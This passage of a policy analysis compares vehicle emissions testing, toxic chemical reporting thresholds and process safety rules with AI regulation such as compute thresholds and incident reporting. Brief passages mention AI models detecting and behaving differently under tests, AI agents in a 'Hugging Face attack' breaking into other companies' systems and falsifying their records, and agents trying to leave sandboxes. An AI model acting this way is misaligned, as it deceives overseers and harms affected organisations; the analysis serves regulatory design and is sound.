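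The difference between petrol and diesel probably explains much of the contrast. Petrol cars rely mainly on a catalytic converter, which works passively once the exhaust reaches it. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the standards had no effect on basic attributes such as horsepower and fuel economy. Software must constantly manage diesel NOx controls, which increase fuel use or wear. This fits the prediction that firms are most likely to game a test when real compliance is expensive.

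The standards also miss much of the pollution because they mainly limit new vehicles, while most emissions in a given year come from vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old. Stricter limits can encourage owners to keep old cars longer. Better testing of new cars would not fix this, because the problem is which vehicles trigger the limits.

### Testing on the road

The EPA's main fix for trucks was to test them in use. *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005) required manufacturers themselves to measure exhaust from heavy diesel vehicles with portable instruments, starting with the 2007 model year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* notes that the rules let an engine emit up to 1.5 times its certified level on the road, and that emission controls could still be almost useless when engines ran at low load.

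That rule did not cover Volkswagen's cars. Regulators checked cars several years after sale, but California's check used the same federal procedure as the original certification, so the software would have recognised the test and the cars would have passed again. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. Carder and colleagues suggested on-road measurements for cars and "surprise" driving cycles that manufacturers could not prepare for. ICCT (2014) reported that a European working group was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval of new cars.

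Outsiders can now look for cheating more systematically. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method that doesn't require access to a car's code. The California Air Resources Board (2025) describes how researchers in California measured the exhaust of about 1,000 individual trucks in each year from 2021 to 2023 and matched their licence plates to engine records.

The results for trucks seem good, though the evidence is thinner than for cars. Cooke writes in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack* (2026) that trucks meeting the later rules emit significantly less soot and NOx. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) found that the EPA had underestimated emissions under its 2007 rules by 0.12 million tons.

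Even with better measurement, regulators still have to decide how strict a limit should be. In July 2026 the EPA proposed changes to its standards for new truck engines, partly to reduce manufacturers' costs. A group of states objected in published comments that the changes would increase pollution (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Which conditions hold for AI

The West Virginia researchers could measure NOx in a unit that everyone accepted, and they checked their portable instruments against laboratory measurements. Dangerous AI capabilities have no such unit, so a score on a test of hacking or biology is a proxy, and experts can disagree about how much danger it represents.

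A car also emits NOx whenever it runs, so a few days of ordinary driving were enough to reveal the excess. Ordinary use is much less likely to reveal a rare and dangerous capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might answer millions of questions without anyone asking for that help. Testers have to ask for it deliberately, which brings back the problem of an artificial test. The conduct of AI agents is more like NOx emissions, because unauthorised access to other companies' systems happens during operation and can leave records. But the developer or hosting company usually holds those records, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of theirs.

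Outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission. They have similar access to released AI models, especially downloadable ones, but no access to models that a developer uses only internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack. When outsiders test a hosted model, they may be testing its safeguards more than its underlying abilities.

AI tests are in some respects cheaper and easier to repeat than emissions tests. A tester can put the same question to a model thousands of times for little money, and can repeat the test exactly if the model is downloadable, though a hosted model may change between tests. Finding out whether a model would really help a novice carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure costs much more, and some such experiments would be too dangerous to run.

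Surprise tests could stop a developer from preparing a model for particular questions, just as surprise driving cycles would stop a carmaker from tuning a car to a known cycle. They would be less useful against models that behave differently when they detect a test, since a model might detect that it is being tested even when the questions are new. Contag and colleagues could find Volkswagen's test detection because engineers had written it as explicit rules and documented it. If an AI model learns during training to detect tests, an inspector may have no such rule or document to find.

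## Toxic chemical reporting and planning in Massachusetts

In Massachusetts, a factory that uses a large amount of a toxic chemical must write a plan for using less of it, but does not have to carry out the plan. Fourteen American states adopted such planning laws in the 1990s. Lori Bennear of Duke University compared factories subject to these laws with factories elsewhere to see whether the plans reduced pollution. She also found that the reporting threshold, the weight of chemical at which a factory must start reporting, can distort the pollution data.

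### Who has to report

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 metric tons of poisonous gas and killed an estimated 2,000 people. Soon afterwards, a smaller release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that led to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that each large plant releases or sends elsewhere as waste.

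Bennear, then named Lori Snyder, described the reporting rules in a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). A plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. The threshold is 10,000 pounds if the plant uses the chemical in another way, such as to clean metal parts. The list has more than 600 chemicals.

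Whether a plant must report depends on how much of a chemical it uses, but the report covers how much it releases. A plant that processes 30,000 pounds and releases 50 therefore has to report, while one that cleans parts with 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not. The amount used, like training compute, is only a rough guide to harm.

Regulators have partly corrected for this by setting lower thresholds for the most dangerous chemicals. MassDEP, the Massachusetts environmental regulator, lists thresholds as low as 0.1 grams for poisons that persist and build up in living things. That is about a hundred million times smaller than 25,000 pounds. The American executive order on AI likewise set a lower compute threshold for biological models. But nobody can test a model before a developer trains it, whereas toxicologists can study a chemical before a factory buys it.

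The federal thresholds also changed on a fixed schedule. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Thresholds for reporting* (2010), the threshold for making or processing a chemical was 75,000 pounds in 1987, 50,000 in 1988 and 25,000 from 1989. Legislators could schedule changes to a compute threshold in the same way, but the EU's AI Act has no such schedule.

### A duty to plan but not to act

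The state's planning duty comes from its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. The Act's section *Toxics use reduction plans* requires a company to evaluate the cost and feasibility of ways to use less of each chemical, project its future use and emissions, and give a schedule and expected savings for the changes it chooses to make. The company may choose to make none, since MassDEP describes a plan as identifying the methods, "if any", that the company intends to implement.

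A certified planner must approve the plan, but the planner can be one of the company's own employees, who may have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor the company pays. The plan stays at the plant, where officials can ask to see it, and the company sends the state only a summary. The company must normally update the plan every two years. These duties are weaker than those in California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them.

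Massachusetts collects more data than the federal government. Plants have to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. Once a plant passes a federal threshold for one chemical, it must also report every other listed chemical it uses in amounts over 10,000 pounds. A plant that processes 30,000 pounds of one chemical and 12,000 pounds of another would report only the first to the EPA but both to Massachusetts.

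### The effect of planning laws on releases

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to examine whether reported releases fell further at plants subject to the planning laws than at other plants. Reported releases were falling across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect.

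They did fall further. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant behind the research, puts the reduction at 30% more than at plants without the duty. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, gives the difference from similar plants as nearly 60,000 pounds.

Plants subject to the laws were also more likely to carry out projects that prevent pollution at its source, such as changing a raw material. This makes it more plausible that planning caused the fall, because such projects reduce releases. Ranson, Cox and colleagues, in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, examined 334,000 of these projects at 21,550 plants between 1991 and 2012. They compared each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, and separately with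 the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the year the plant carried it out. Changes to raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

Plants had a reason to carry out parts of their plans even though the law did not require it. Coglianese and Nash expect managers will tend to make the changes that pay for themselves once the law has made them look for savings, which fits Coglianese and Lazer's theory of planning.

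The 30% figure alone cannot show whether progress then slowed, as that theory also predicts. Ranson and colleagues' data on electronics plants hint that it did. Where plants started a project in 2003, releases dropped sharply that year relative to other releases in the industry, and then the two groups moved roughly in parallel. If that pattern is typical, a plant needs new projects to keep improving. But some participants at the workshop that Coglianese and Nash summarise expected larger gains later, because new information takes time to reach the engineers who design products and processes.

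### Other explanations for the fall

States chose whether to pass planning laws, and a state whose residents care about pollution may also pressure factories in other ways. In the same EPA collection, Kraft, Abel and Stephan studied 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. They compared states by the ratio of plants that cut their releases to plants that increased them. Membership of conservation groups was the strongest predictor of this ratio, and their measure of state pollution-prevention policy was not a significant predictor.

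This is weak evidence against Bennear's result. The main analysis covered only 40 states and treated a plant that cut ten pounds the same as one that cut 100,000. Bennear's study had data on individual plants and controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, and differences between plants and firms. But no study can control for pressures that nobody recorded, and controls can change a result a great deal. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) describes a study of sulphur dioxide by the economist Michael Greenstone. Sulphur dioxide fell faster in counties under stricter federal rules, but once Greenstone accounted for other causes, the rules seemed to have had only a small effect.

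The effect of planning is also hard to separate from the effects of the requirements that came with it. According to Stavins and Miller, the 14 states also made plants file public progress reports, which let outsiders compare plants. In Massachusetts, plants pay an annual fee that depends partly on how many listed chemicals they use above the thresholds. The fees pay for training, grants and technical help, according to TURI's *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA)*. An AI law that copied only the duty to plan might therefore achieve less.

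Publicity alone does not seem to explain the result, at least in chlorine manufacturing. Stavins and Miller report that plants that had to report to the federal inventory were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology, or to close if their technology was old.

Later work broadly supports Bennear. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect releases. It also finds a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. Because that law applied nationwide, Bennear's 30% is best read as the additional effect of the state laws.

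The results are weaker for programmes that the government did not impose. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 plants, some of which had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it. Managers at the plants that had done so reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills, but not in other areas. In a voluntary EPA programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements came before the programme started. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main way to protect the environment.

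### Releases that vanish from the data

All these studies of the inventory rely on reports from plants, and a plant can stop reporting a chemical while still releasing it. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other, because its use of the other has fallen below the threshold. Its recorded releases fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, but if it still releases 500 pounds of the unreported chemical, its actual releases are 995 pounds.

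Massachusetts asks plants why they stopped reporting a chemical, which the federal data do not show. In a 2004 paper for the EPA workshop, Bennear counted 3,758 cases in the 1990s in which a Massachusetts plant stopped reporting a chemical. Plants gave a reason in 1,271 of these cases, and in 844 of those (66%) they said they still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. For the other cases, Bennear predicted the reason from the plant's industry, the year, its releases and how far it had been above the threshold. Altogether, about 70% of the plants that stopped reporting a chemical seemed to be still using it.

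Nobody knows how much these plants kept releasing, so Bennear calculated the state's total under three assumptions. The figures, in millions of pounds, cover only chemicals and industries that were subject to the law throughout.

| Assumption about unreported releases | 1991 | 1999 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are zero | 43.3 | 20.0 | 54% |
| They fall by about 5% a year | 45.2 | 28.8 | 36% |
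| They stay at the last reported level | 45.3 | 31.3 | 31% |

People who use the inventory normally make the first assumption without noticing it. If the last one is correct, the share of the recorded fall that did not really happen is:

(54 − 31) ÷ 54 ≈ 43%

The published version, *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008), gives the share as up to 40%. This is a worst case, and the share is about a third under the middle assumption. Counting only the plants that said they had dropped below the threshold gives about 15%, but this leaves out the many plants that gave no reason.

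Some evidence supports the worst case. In 287 cases a plant dropped below the threshold and later rose above it again, and its releases were then on average 796 pounds higher than in its last report. But plants that come back may differ from those that stay below. The estimate also depends on which releases one counts. For on-site releases, which were falling by about 20% a year, the worst case is 47%, but the middle assumption gives about 9%.

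The threshold distorts comparisons between plants even more than it distorts the trend. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their total releases, up to 45% were in the wrong group. Errors were most common among the plants that appeared cleanest, because a low total can mean that a plant releases little or that it has stopped reporting. Up to two-thirds of these plants belonged in a dirtier group, while at most a quarter of the plants that appeared dirtiest belonged in a cleaner one.

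Stavins and Miller call the plants' behaviour strategic, which would confirm the prediction that firms just above a threshold move below it. Among plants that stopped reporting a chemical, those that had been closer to the threshold were more likely to have dropped below it while still using the chemical. But a plant that uses 10,500 pounds may drop below 10,000 after a slow year without trying to avoid reporting. Some of the change is also a real reduction in chemical use. A plant that goes from 12,000 pounds to 9,000 has cut its use by a quarter, although its recorded releases fall to zero.

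The same problem could affect Bennear's estimate for planning laws. If planning led more plants to drop below the threshold, part of the 30% would reflect missing data. She therefore recommends tracking the number of chemicals that plants report as well as the pounds they release, and her 2007 study examined both. If the pounds fall but the number of chemicals does not, the improvement is more likely to be real.

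Researchers can also make the opposite error and underestimate how effective the average project was. Ranson and colleagues left out any year in which a plant did not report a chemical, instead of counting it as zero. If a project succeeds so well that the plant drops below the threshold, the later reductions disappear from the data.

### A lower threshold for lead

The EPA lowered the threshold for lead to 100 pounds for the 2001 reports. According to Bennear's paper for the EPA workshop, the number of plants that reported lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, while the reported weight rose only from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Plants that had not reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds, or about 8% of the new total. The EPA had estimated that reporting under the lower threshold would cost $80 million in the first year, or roughly $12,000 for each additional plant.

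So the old threshold had missed most of the plants but little of the lead. This is common when a few large sources dominate. In 1999, for example, 50 of the 21,000 plants in the inventory accounted for 31% of all releases. A high threshold works well for covering most of a total, but less well against catastrophic AI harm, because one dangerous model below the threshold could matter more than all the harmless ones above it.

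Bennear suggested that the EPA either ask plants why they had stopped reporting or lower or remove the thresholds. John Dombrowski, an official in charge of the inventory, told the workshop, "that's not going to happen." The agency later proposed raising the threshold for some plants, and Stavins and Miller warned that this would make it harder to tell whether pollution was really falling.

### Incident records and planning duties for AI

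California could misread its AI incident reports in the same way. Suppose a developer has two models trained on more than 10^26 operations, and each causes five reportable incidents a year. The developer then replaces one with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 operations that also causes five incidents a year. The state would receive five mandatory reports instead of ten, and readers of its annual summary could conclude that the law had halved incidents. Officials could not easily find the reason for the drop, because SB 53 does not require developers to disclose their compute.

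Massachusetts's experience suggests some inexpensive remedies. The state could require a developer to explain why a new model is not covered when the model it replaces was. It could also publish the number of covered models alongside the number of incidents, and collect compute totals for models somewhat below the threshold. An optional question would not be enough, since only a third of the Massachusetts plants answered the one they were given.

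The evidence on planning is more encouraging for AI laws, but the financial incentives differ. Factories often save money by using less of a chemical, while many AI safety measures, such as delaying a release for more tests, only cost the developer money. California requires developers to follow their plans, so it does not rely on them finding savings, but they still decide how ambitious those plans are.

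In Stavins and Miller's theoretical model, Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning duties holds only if more planning strongly reduces the risk. Bennear could check that condition for toxic chemicals because the inventory recorded releases separately from the plans, in states with and without planning laws. Nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic AI risk. Incident reports come closest, but they can show only whether planning reduces the types of incident that are frequent enough to be counted.

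Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. Bennear's study included 31,000 plants, while California's law probably covers fewer than ten companies. A developer that writes a safety plan for California will probably also use it elsewhere. Researchers might do better to compare models from the same developer, as Ranson and colleagues compared chemicals at the same plant, and see whether incidents fell faster for covered models than for others. The state would then need incident reports on models below the compute threshold, which SB 53 encourages but does not require.

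## Quantity thresholds in chemical process safety

American chemical plants have operated since the 1990s under rules much like California's AI law. Once a plant holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, its operator must analyse what could go wrong, write procedures to prevent it and follow them. Accidents have exposed weaknesses in both the lists and the way companies measured safety. Some plants exploded because of unlisted chemicals, and a 2005 explosion killed 15 people at a refinery that was covered by the rules and had a low injury rate.

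### The two American rules

Congress ordered both rules in 1990, after the Bhopal disaster. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its process safety management rule in 1992 to protect workers. The EPA followed in 1996 with the Risk Management Program, which protects people outside the plant. According to Coglianese and Lazer, the agencies coordinated their rules so that one management system can satisfy both.

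OSHA lists more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals, each with its own threshold, according to J. J. Keller's *Process safety management*. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* sets a general threshold of 10,000 pounds for flammable gases and many flammable liquids. More toxic chemicals can have lower thresholds. For example, hydrogen fluoride is lethal at 30 parts per million and has a threshold of 1,000 pounds, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026).

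Both agencies base their thresholds on how much of a chemical is present at one time, whereas the Toxics Release Inventory bases its thresholds on the amount a plant handles in a year. Measuring the amount present makes sense for preventing disasters, because a plant that uses 50,000 pounds of a toxic gas a year but never holds more than 500 pounds cannot release more than 500 pounds at once.

The main duty under OSHA's rule is the process hazard analysis. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a firm must study each chemical process separately and rank the processes by factors such as how many workers an accident could affect. It must then identify possible safeguards, such as alarms, control equipment or training. The firm must also write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies, certify them every year and audit its compliance every three years.

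The EPA also requires a worst-case release scenario, an accident history and coordination with local emergency services. It sorts processes into three programs with different duties.

| Program | Processes | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No release with offsite consequences in five years, and no public places such as schools within range of the worst-case release | Minimal |
| 2 | Those that fit neither of the other programs | Hazard assessment, emergency response and a simplified prevention program |
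| 3 | Not eligible for Program 1, and either under OSHA's rule or in a listed industry | A full prevention program, almost identical to OSHA's |

The EPA first filters plants by the quantity of hazardous chemicals they hold, then partly by the harm an accident could do. Two plants with identical tanks can have different duties if only one is next to a school. California's AI law also has a second filter, the developer's revenue, but revenue is a poor indicator of how much harm a model could do.

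### Seveso's two tiers

The European Union regulates similar plants under *Directive 2012/18/EU*, usually called the Seveso directive after an Italian town where an accident released dioxin in 1976. The directive sets two thresholds for each type of dangerous substance.

An operator above the lower threshold must tell the authorities which substances it has and how much of each. It must also write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. An operator above the upper threshold must also produce a safety report showing that it has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. For a new site above the upper threshold, the authorities must give the operator their conclusions on the report before construction or operation starts.

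The directive names 48 substances or groups of substances but also covers whole categories, such as explosives and acutely toxic chemicals. A new poison can therefore fall under the law without being added to the list. If a substance has no official classification but could cause accidents similar to those that classified substances cause, the operator must provisionally assign it to the closest category. Operators must also count dangerous substances that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control, as dioxin did at Seveso.

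### Adding quantities together

A site could hold several dangerous chemicals and stay just below the threshold for each. To prevent this, the directive has a summation rule:

Sum = q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the largest quantity of a substance likely to be present at one time, and Q is the threshold for that substance. The directive applies if the sum is 1 or more. Take a site with three toxic gases, using the thresholds in the European Union's annex to the directive:

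| Substance | Tonnes on site | Lower threshold | Share of lower threshold | Upper threshold | Share of upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 25 | 0.16 |
| Ammonia | 15 | 50 | 0.30 | 200 | 0.075 |
| Hydrogen chloride (liquefied) | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 250 | 0.04 |
| Sum | | | 1.10 | | 0.275 |

No gas reaches its own threshold, but the lower-tier sum is above 1, so the operator has lower-tier duties. The upper-tier sum is far below 1, so it does not have to write a safety report.

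Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards. A site with 60% of the threshold for poisons and 60% of the threshold for explosives is therefore not covered, if none of the substances is both toxic and explosive. An operator can also ignore a substance if the site has no more than 2% of the threshold quantity and keeps it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

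### A summation rule for training runs

An AI law could use the same formula, with each model's training compute in place of q and the compute threshold in place of Q. The rescinded American executive order, for example, had a threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for biological ones. Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and a biological model with 6 × 10^22, and builds an agent that uses both:

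Sum = (5 × 10^25 ÷ 10^26) + (6 × 10^22 ÷ 10^23) = 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1

The order would have covered neither model, but a summation rule would cover the pair.

Legislators would have to define which training runs are related. Seveso adds the chemicals at one site because a single fire can reach all of them. The nearest AI equivalents are models that work together in one system and models built from the same original model. When models share an original, its training should count only once. If two models start from the same run of 4 × 10^25 operations and each receives another 3 × 10^25, the total is 10^26, not 1.4 × 10^26. A version of the 2% rule could let developers ignore isolated experiments of up to 2 × 10^24 operations under a 10^26 threshold.

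Adding up quantities makes more sense for chemicals than for AI models. Ten tonnes of chlorine are about as dangerous in two tanks as in one if the same accident could break both. But ten models trained with 10^25 operations each usually cannot do everything that one model trained with 10^26 can. Adding up compute would be most useful when a developer splits the work between models and then combines the models. The EU already does this when a developer merges models' weights, but not when separate models work together.

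### Accidents with unlisted chemicals

Chemical lists and quantity thresholds work poorly for reactive chemicals, which can release heat or gas violently under the wrong conditions. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, studied these chemicals in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). It used more than 40 data sources and found 167 serious accidents in the United States between 1980 and 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's rule covered, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

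The gaps came partly from how the agencies chose their chemicals. OSHA took its reactive chemicals from a fire-protection association's 1975 list, selecting those with either of the two highest instability ratings. The EPA selected chemicals for toxicity and flammability and did not consider reactivity.

A longer list would not solve the whole problem, because reactivity depends on temperature, pressure, concentration and what else is in the tank. Two chemicals that are fairly safe apart may explode when mixed. ISHN's *Reactives need tighter regulation says U.S. Chemical Safety Board* reported that the CSB concluded lists were an inadequate basis for coverage and that regulators should consider combinations of chemicals and the conditions of each process.

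This confirms the prediction that a quantity threshold will miss hazards that depend on factors other than quantity. It does not show that the rules failed to prevent accidents with listed chemicals. OSHA's rule did not exist for the first 12 years of the study period, and if the rules work, they should reduce accidents with listed chemicals and so raise the share involving unlisted ones.

The regulators could instead cover any process found dangerous in a hazard evaluation, which is one of the alternatives CSB considered. But a firm would have to do the evaluation before it knew whether the law required one. A list is much easier to use because a manager can check it in minutes.

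Later accidents involved the same gap. Primatech, a safety consultancy, describes CSB's investigation of a 2020 explosion at Optima Belle, a West Virginia company that was drying an unlisted reactive chemical. Neither rule covered the process, and the company had no process safety program. After another explosion, CSB pointed to the simple precaution of storing incompatible chemicals in separate areas and in containers of different colours. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board calls for stronger standards on reactive chemicals* reports that CSB again asked both agencies to cover reactive hazards.

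OSHA's rule also leaves gaps by exempting some storage tanks, including ones connected to processes it covers. In comments to OSHA, CSB described a 2009 fire at a Utah refinery, where vapour from such a tank ignited and seriously burned four workers. The refinery had not analysed the effects of its switch to a material that evaporated more easily.

Like a reactive chemical, an AI model is more or less dangerous depending on the conditions of use. A model that can only answer questions may be harmless, while the same model, with the same training compute, can break into a company's computer systems if it has stolen passwords and internet access.

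### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser store in the town of West, Texas. About 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board wraps up investigation into 2013 West Fertilizer blast*. CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) reports that the explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people.

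Neither OSHA nor the EPA had ammonium nitrate on its list. CSB's *West Preliminary Findings* notes that OSHA's rule also exempted retailers. The EPA's program covered the site only because ammonia was stored there, so the company had to plan for an ammonia leak but had no such duty for ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. CSB found that employees and emergency responders knew more about the dangers of ammonia than about those of ammonium nitrate. The EPA's program may have contributed to this by directing attention to the listed chemical, much as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict.

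After the accident, fertiliser retailers opposed removing their exemption. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* quotes a trade group saying that this would cost the industry more than $100 million without improving safety, since the ammonia tanks in West had survived the blast. The group had a point about the tanks. Ending the exemption without also listing ammonium nitrate, the chemical that killed people, would have made retailers do more only about ammonia.

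Listing ammonium nitrate would still not have been enough if the threshold had been too high. Seveso's lower-tier threshold for fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tonnes, and the 30 tons that exploded were about 2% of that. The threshold drops to 10 tonnes for ammonium nitrate that fails to meet certain specifications, so whether the site was covered would have depended on the quality of the fertiliser and how much was stored.

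CSB asked the EPA to add ammonium nitrate to its list. The EPA left it out of its 2017 amendments, and CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2019) marked the response unacceptable. In February 2023 the EPA told CSB it would consider listing the chemical in a future rule, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023). The 14 issues in the EPA's 2026 proposal do not include it. AI legislators who plan to correct a threshold after the first accident should not assume the correction will be quick.

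### Texas City's low injury rate

OSHA's rule covered BP's refinery in Texas City, which was above the thresholds. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into an old vent system that was open to the air, and the vapour exploded. The accident killed 15 people, most of them in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180.

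BP had been tracking safety largely by its rate of personal injuries, which at Texas City was low. American employers usually calculate this rate as injuries per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

Injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 employees who work 4 million hours a year. If 40 of them are injured in a year, the injury rate is 2 per 200,000 hours worked. If the refinery then gives out better gloves and repairs its stairs, injuries might fall to 20 and the rate to 1. A broken level gauge on a tower does not affect the rate. If the tower later explodes and kills or injures 195 employees, the rate rises by almost 10, but only after the explosion.

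CSB concluded in its 2007 report on the accident that the low injury rate had misled BP about the risk of a major accident. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached much the same conclusion about BP's five American refineries. The same vent system had released flammable material at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. These releases were better warnings, but such releases do not affect an injury rate unless someone is hurt.

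Unlike Volkswagen, BP did not need to falsify anything for the measure to mislead, because slips and burns have different causes from explosions. OSHA had inspected the Texas City refinery after earlier deaths without identifying the likelihood of a catastrophe, which fits the prediction that duties to plan work badly if inspectors cannot challenge a firm's safety work.

### Leading indicators

Injuries and explosions are lagging indicators, which record harm or failures that have already happened. Leading indicators track whether a firm's safeguards are in good condition. In a 2006 guide, Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommended using both for each important safeguard. For an alarm on a tank, a leading indicator could be the share of tests done on time, and a lagging indicator could be the number of times the alarm fails when it is needed.

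After Texas City, CSB asked the industry to develop common indicators. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, published a standard with four tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or of a large quantity | A gas leak that kills a worker |
| 2 | Smaller releases | A leak that causes a minor fire |
| 3 | Demands on safety systems | A tower exceeding its safe operating limit |
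| 4 | Weaknesses in how the firm runs its safety program | Overdue inspections |

The standard expects companies to publish figures for the first two tiers and use the others mainly inside the plant. This is reasonable because plants differ too much for an outsider to compare their overdue inspections, but it means the public sees the least predictive figures.

Leading indicators also have problems. A manager can clear a backlog of overdue inspections by making each one shorter, and a rise in reported near misses may mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that workers have become more willing to report. Regulators can reduce these problems by using the indicators to choose which plants to inspect rather than to fine firms.

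For an AI developer, the equivalent of Tier 3 might be an agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails, and the equivalent of Tier 4 might be a backlog of unreviewed agent logs. Except for the deception clause, California's incident reporting rules mostly cover the equivalent of Tier 1, and they do not require developers to report either of these examples.

### Accident rates under the EPA's program

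In its 2026 proposal, the EPA reports that accidents fell from 147 at 12,396 registered facilities in 2014 to 81 at 11,510 in 2023:

2014: 147 ÷ 12,396 ≈ 11.9 accidents per 1,000 facilities

2023: 81 ÷ 11,510 ≈ 7.0 accidents per 1,000 facilities

The rate fell by about 41%. The EPA concludes that many facilities already had successful prevention programs and did not need the extra duties it had added in 2024. But the proposal gives the same two accident counts both for all facilities and for Program 3 alone, which can be right only if Programs 1 and 2 had no accidents in either year.

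Even if the counts are correct, they cannot show that the program caused the fall. Bennear could compare states with and without planning laws, but the EPA's program applies across the country. Newer equipment or lower production could also have reduced accidents. The number of registered facilities fell by 7%, and some may have left the program by dropping below a threshold, as Massachusetts plants did. Researchers might compare facilities just above and just below a threshold, but those below it do not have to report their accidents to the program.

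New Jersey has long required plants to consider safer technology, but it probably has too few accidents to be a useful comparison group. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and it used this as a reason to drop a similar federal duty. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents to judge, between zero and two a year in the relevant industries. A state that averages one accident a year will have none in about 37% of years by chance. If a law halved the average, this would rise only to 61%, so detecting the difference could take decades.

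The national figures also don't show the large differences between facilities. The 2024 rule placed its heaviest duties on 662 refineries and chemical plants, which are about 6% of all facilities but had 27% of the accidents with offsite effects between 2014 and 2023. That comparison overstates how well the rule's criteria identified dangerous plants in advance, because one of the criteria was a recent accident.

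The EPA responds that about 72% of the 662 plants had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023, so the duties would burden many safe plants. But the accident-free plants may be just as dangerous as the others. If every plant had the same 5% chance of an accident each year, about 77% would still go five years without one.

Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the accident figures date from before the 2024 rule's main duties took effect. The figures therefore cannot show whether those duties would have prevented more accidents. They are somewhat better evidence for the EPA's claim that accidents can fall without those duties.

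By contrast, SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that chemical releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both trends could be real, since the EPA's figures end in 2023 and cover only the facilities in its program.

### The EPA rule in 2025 and 2026

The EPA added duties in 2017, removed most of them in 2019 and brought many back in 2024. According to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, the agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule. In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of that rule.

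The 2024 rule required refineries and chemical plants to evaluate ways to make their processes less dangerous, such as replacing hydrogen fluoride with a safer chemical. The 662 plants also had to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. In its largest change, the proposal would end both duties for existing plants and require the evaluation only for new Program 3 processes. Plants would also no longer have to explain why they rejected a safety recommendation, which would make it harder for an inspector to judge whether a plan had been prepared carefully.

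Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the EPA had received about 31,000 comments and expected to issue a final rule late in the year. Until then the 2024 rule remains law, but plants have until May 2027 to comply with most of its new duties, so they may never have to comply with them.

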